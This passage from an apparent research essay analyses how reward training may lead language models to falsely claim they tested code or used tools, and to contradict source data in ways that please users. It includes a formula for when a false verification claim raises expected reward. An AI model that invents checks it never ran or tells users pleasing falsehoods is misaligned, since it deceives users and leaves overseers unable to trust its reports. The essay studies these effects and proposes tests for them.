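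If a program checks only the final answer, a response gets the same reward with or without the sentence "I tested this code". The reward therefore neither discourages nor encourages the false report. A preference for routes that take less work would have to come from something else, such as a penalty for long responses or a limit on their length.

A false report can earn more if a person or a judge model reads it. Suppose the judge gives *b* extra points for a claim to have checked the work, detects a false claim with probability *d*, and subtracts *k* points when it does. Adding the false claim raises the expected score if

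(1 − *d*)*b* > *dk*, which means *d* < *b*/(*b* + *k*).

With a bonus of 0.2 and a penalty of 1, the false claim increases the expected reward if the judge would detect it less than about 17% of the time. A judge who sees only the final response could easily detect fewer than that, while one who can read the log should catch nearly all of them.

Imitation could also produce such reports without a reward. People who post a working program often add, usually truthfully, that they tested it. A model that learned from their writing may produce the same sentence because it fits the answer. Imitation also easily explains the claim to have a laptop, since many people who do the same work have one. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* states that these models are trained to reason through reinforcement learning, so the reward may have had an effect too, but this alone doesn't show what the reward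 favoured.

The false word counts in OpenAI's confession experiment are the closest example of a reward favouring a false report. The evidence here is weaker for reports of tool use. A reward based on outcomes clearly leaves out the accuracy of the report, and some judges plausibly give credit for invented checks. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks. The first copy's judge would read only the response, while the second copy's judge would also read the log. If false reports became more common only in the first copy, the reward would be the likely cause.

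Some researchers have started to score the reasoning steps before the final answer. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) proposes adding the steps' average factuality to the usual reward for a correct answer. This addresses part of the problem, but a step can state a correct fact while misreporting what the model did. The sentence "I looked this up, and the FDA approved the vaccine in 2019" contains a true date even if the model looked up nothing, so a scorer would also have to check the transcript for the lookup.

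### Contradictions that please the rater

Of these errors, contradictions seem to fit proxy optimisation worst. If an article says 2019, a rater who has read it will not prefer a summary that says 2021, and grading against an answer key will catch the wrong year. These rewards should make models follow their sources more closely. When Wei and colleagues trained a model that was given retrieved documents, even a reward for accuracy alone lowered its error rate.

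The shopping experiment partly supports this view and partly contradicts it. Training made the model less likely to contradict the table in ways that would disappoint the user, but much more likely to contradict it in ways that would please them. When the table showed that a product had the feature, the share of responses that denied it fell from 3.7% to 1.2% after training. When the table showed that the product lacked the feature, the share that claimed it was there rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

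Liang and colleagues argue that the reward increased unsupported claims more than contradictions, which is true of the odds but not of the rates. The odds of a "yes" rose about 21-fold when the entry was missing and 16-fold when the table said "no", while the rate rose 4.0 times and 5.8 times respectively. The effect on contradictions is large by either measure, so a flawed reward can increase them too.

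The next question is whether the model had misread the table. Liang and colleagues asked it separate multiple-choice questions about the feature and used the probability of its answer, *p*, as a measure of what it had represented as true. They then compared *p* with the explicit claim, *y*, which is 1 for "has the feature" and 0 for "lacks it". Their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |*r*(*p*, *y*)|,

where *r* is the correlation between the two. The index is near 0 when claims closely follow the multiple-choice answers and near 1 when they are unrelated. After preference training it rose by about 0.29.

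They interpret this to mean that the model had mostly retained the information but no longer reported it faithfully. The index is a rough measure, because it would also rise if a model almost always answered "yes", and the first token of a multiple-choice answer may not capture everything the model has computed. Still, misreading alone would be unlikely to make pleasing errors more common and disappointing ones rarer. These contradictions probably have little in common with a summary that gives the wrong year by mistake.

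The contradictions seem to have been rewarded because users preferred a particular answer and couldn't see the source that ruled it out. A customer who asks about a refund, or a manager who hopes for good sales figures, may be in a similar position. In ordinary summarisation neither condition normally holds, since readers rarely care which year a summary gives and a rater can open the article.

A grader could also reward contradictions because it uses a different standard from the task. Suppose it compares answers with the facts of the world, while the user wanted to know what a document says. Let *m* be the probability that the model's memory is right and *s* the probability that the document is right, and assume that the two are independent. If exactly one of them is right, the probability that it is the memory is

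*m*(1 − *s*) / [*m*(1 − *s*) + *s*(1 − *m*)],

which is more than one half whenever *m* is greater than *s*. With *m* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.8, it is about 69%. Training with this grader would therefore favour answers from memory over answers from the document. Given the altered Ebola article, the model would learn to answer "2019" instead of "2021".

Such a contradiction counts as proxy optimisation if the developers wanted a summary of the article, because the grader then rewarded a departure from their goal. If they wanted an answer to a question about the world, the contradiction was the intended behaviour and the grader was right to reward it. The problem disappears when the documents are accurate, because *s* is then 1 and contradicting the document never increases the reward.

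Comparisons between finished models don't settle how common such effects are. Chen and colleagues cite Vectara's summarisation leaderboard as suggesting that reasoning models hallucinate more than others, but a single rate of inconsistent summaries can include both contradictions and additions. In their own comparison, which used closed-book questions, 44.7% of claims from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 were supported, compared with 55.0% from DeepSeek-V3. The figures were 38.3% for the reasoning model QwQ 32B and 51.4% for Qwen 2.5 32B. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning for the reasoning models concentrated on mathematics and programming and neglected facts. If so, the reward left out factual accuracy, but it didn't necessarily favour any particular false claim.

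For contradictions that please the rater, the proxy is evident and the increase after training is large. The false answer's higher score is inferred, but the inference is well supported. The shopping experiment doesn't show that a different reward would remove these contradictions. Nothing in these experiments suggests that a reward favours contradictions that come from misreading. One experiment could test both kinds, as well as the grader that prefers true answers. Researchers would train copies of one model on the same documents, some accurate and some altered, and vary only whether the grader checks answers against the document, checks them against real-world facts or asks a user who can see neither. They would then count wrong details separately by whether the answer pleased the user, matched the model's memory or did neither.
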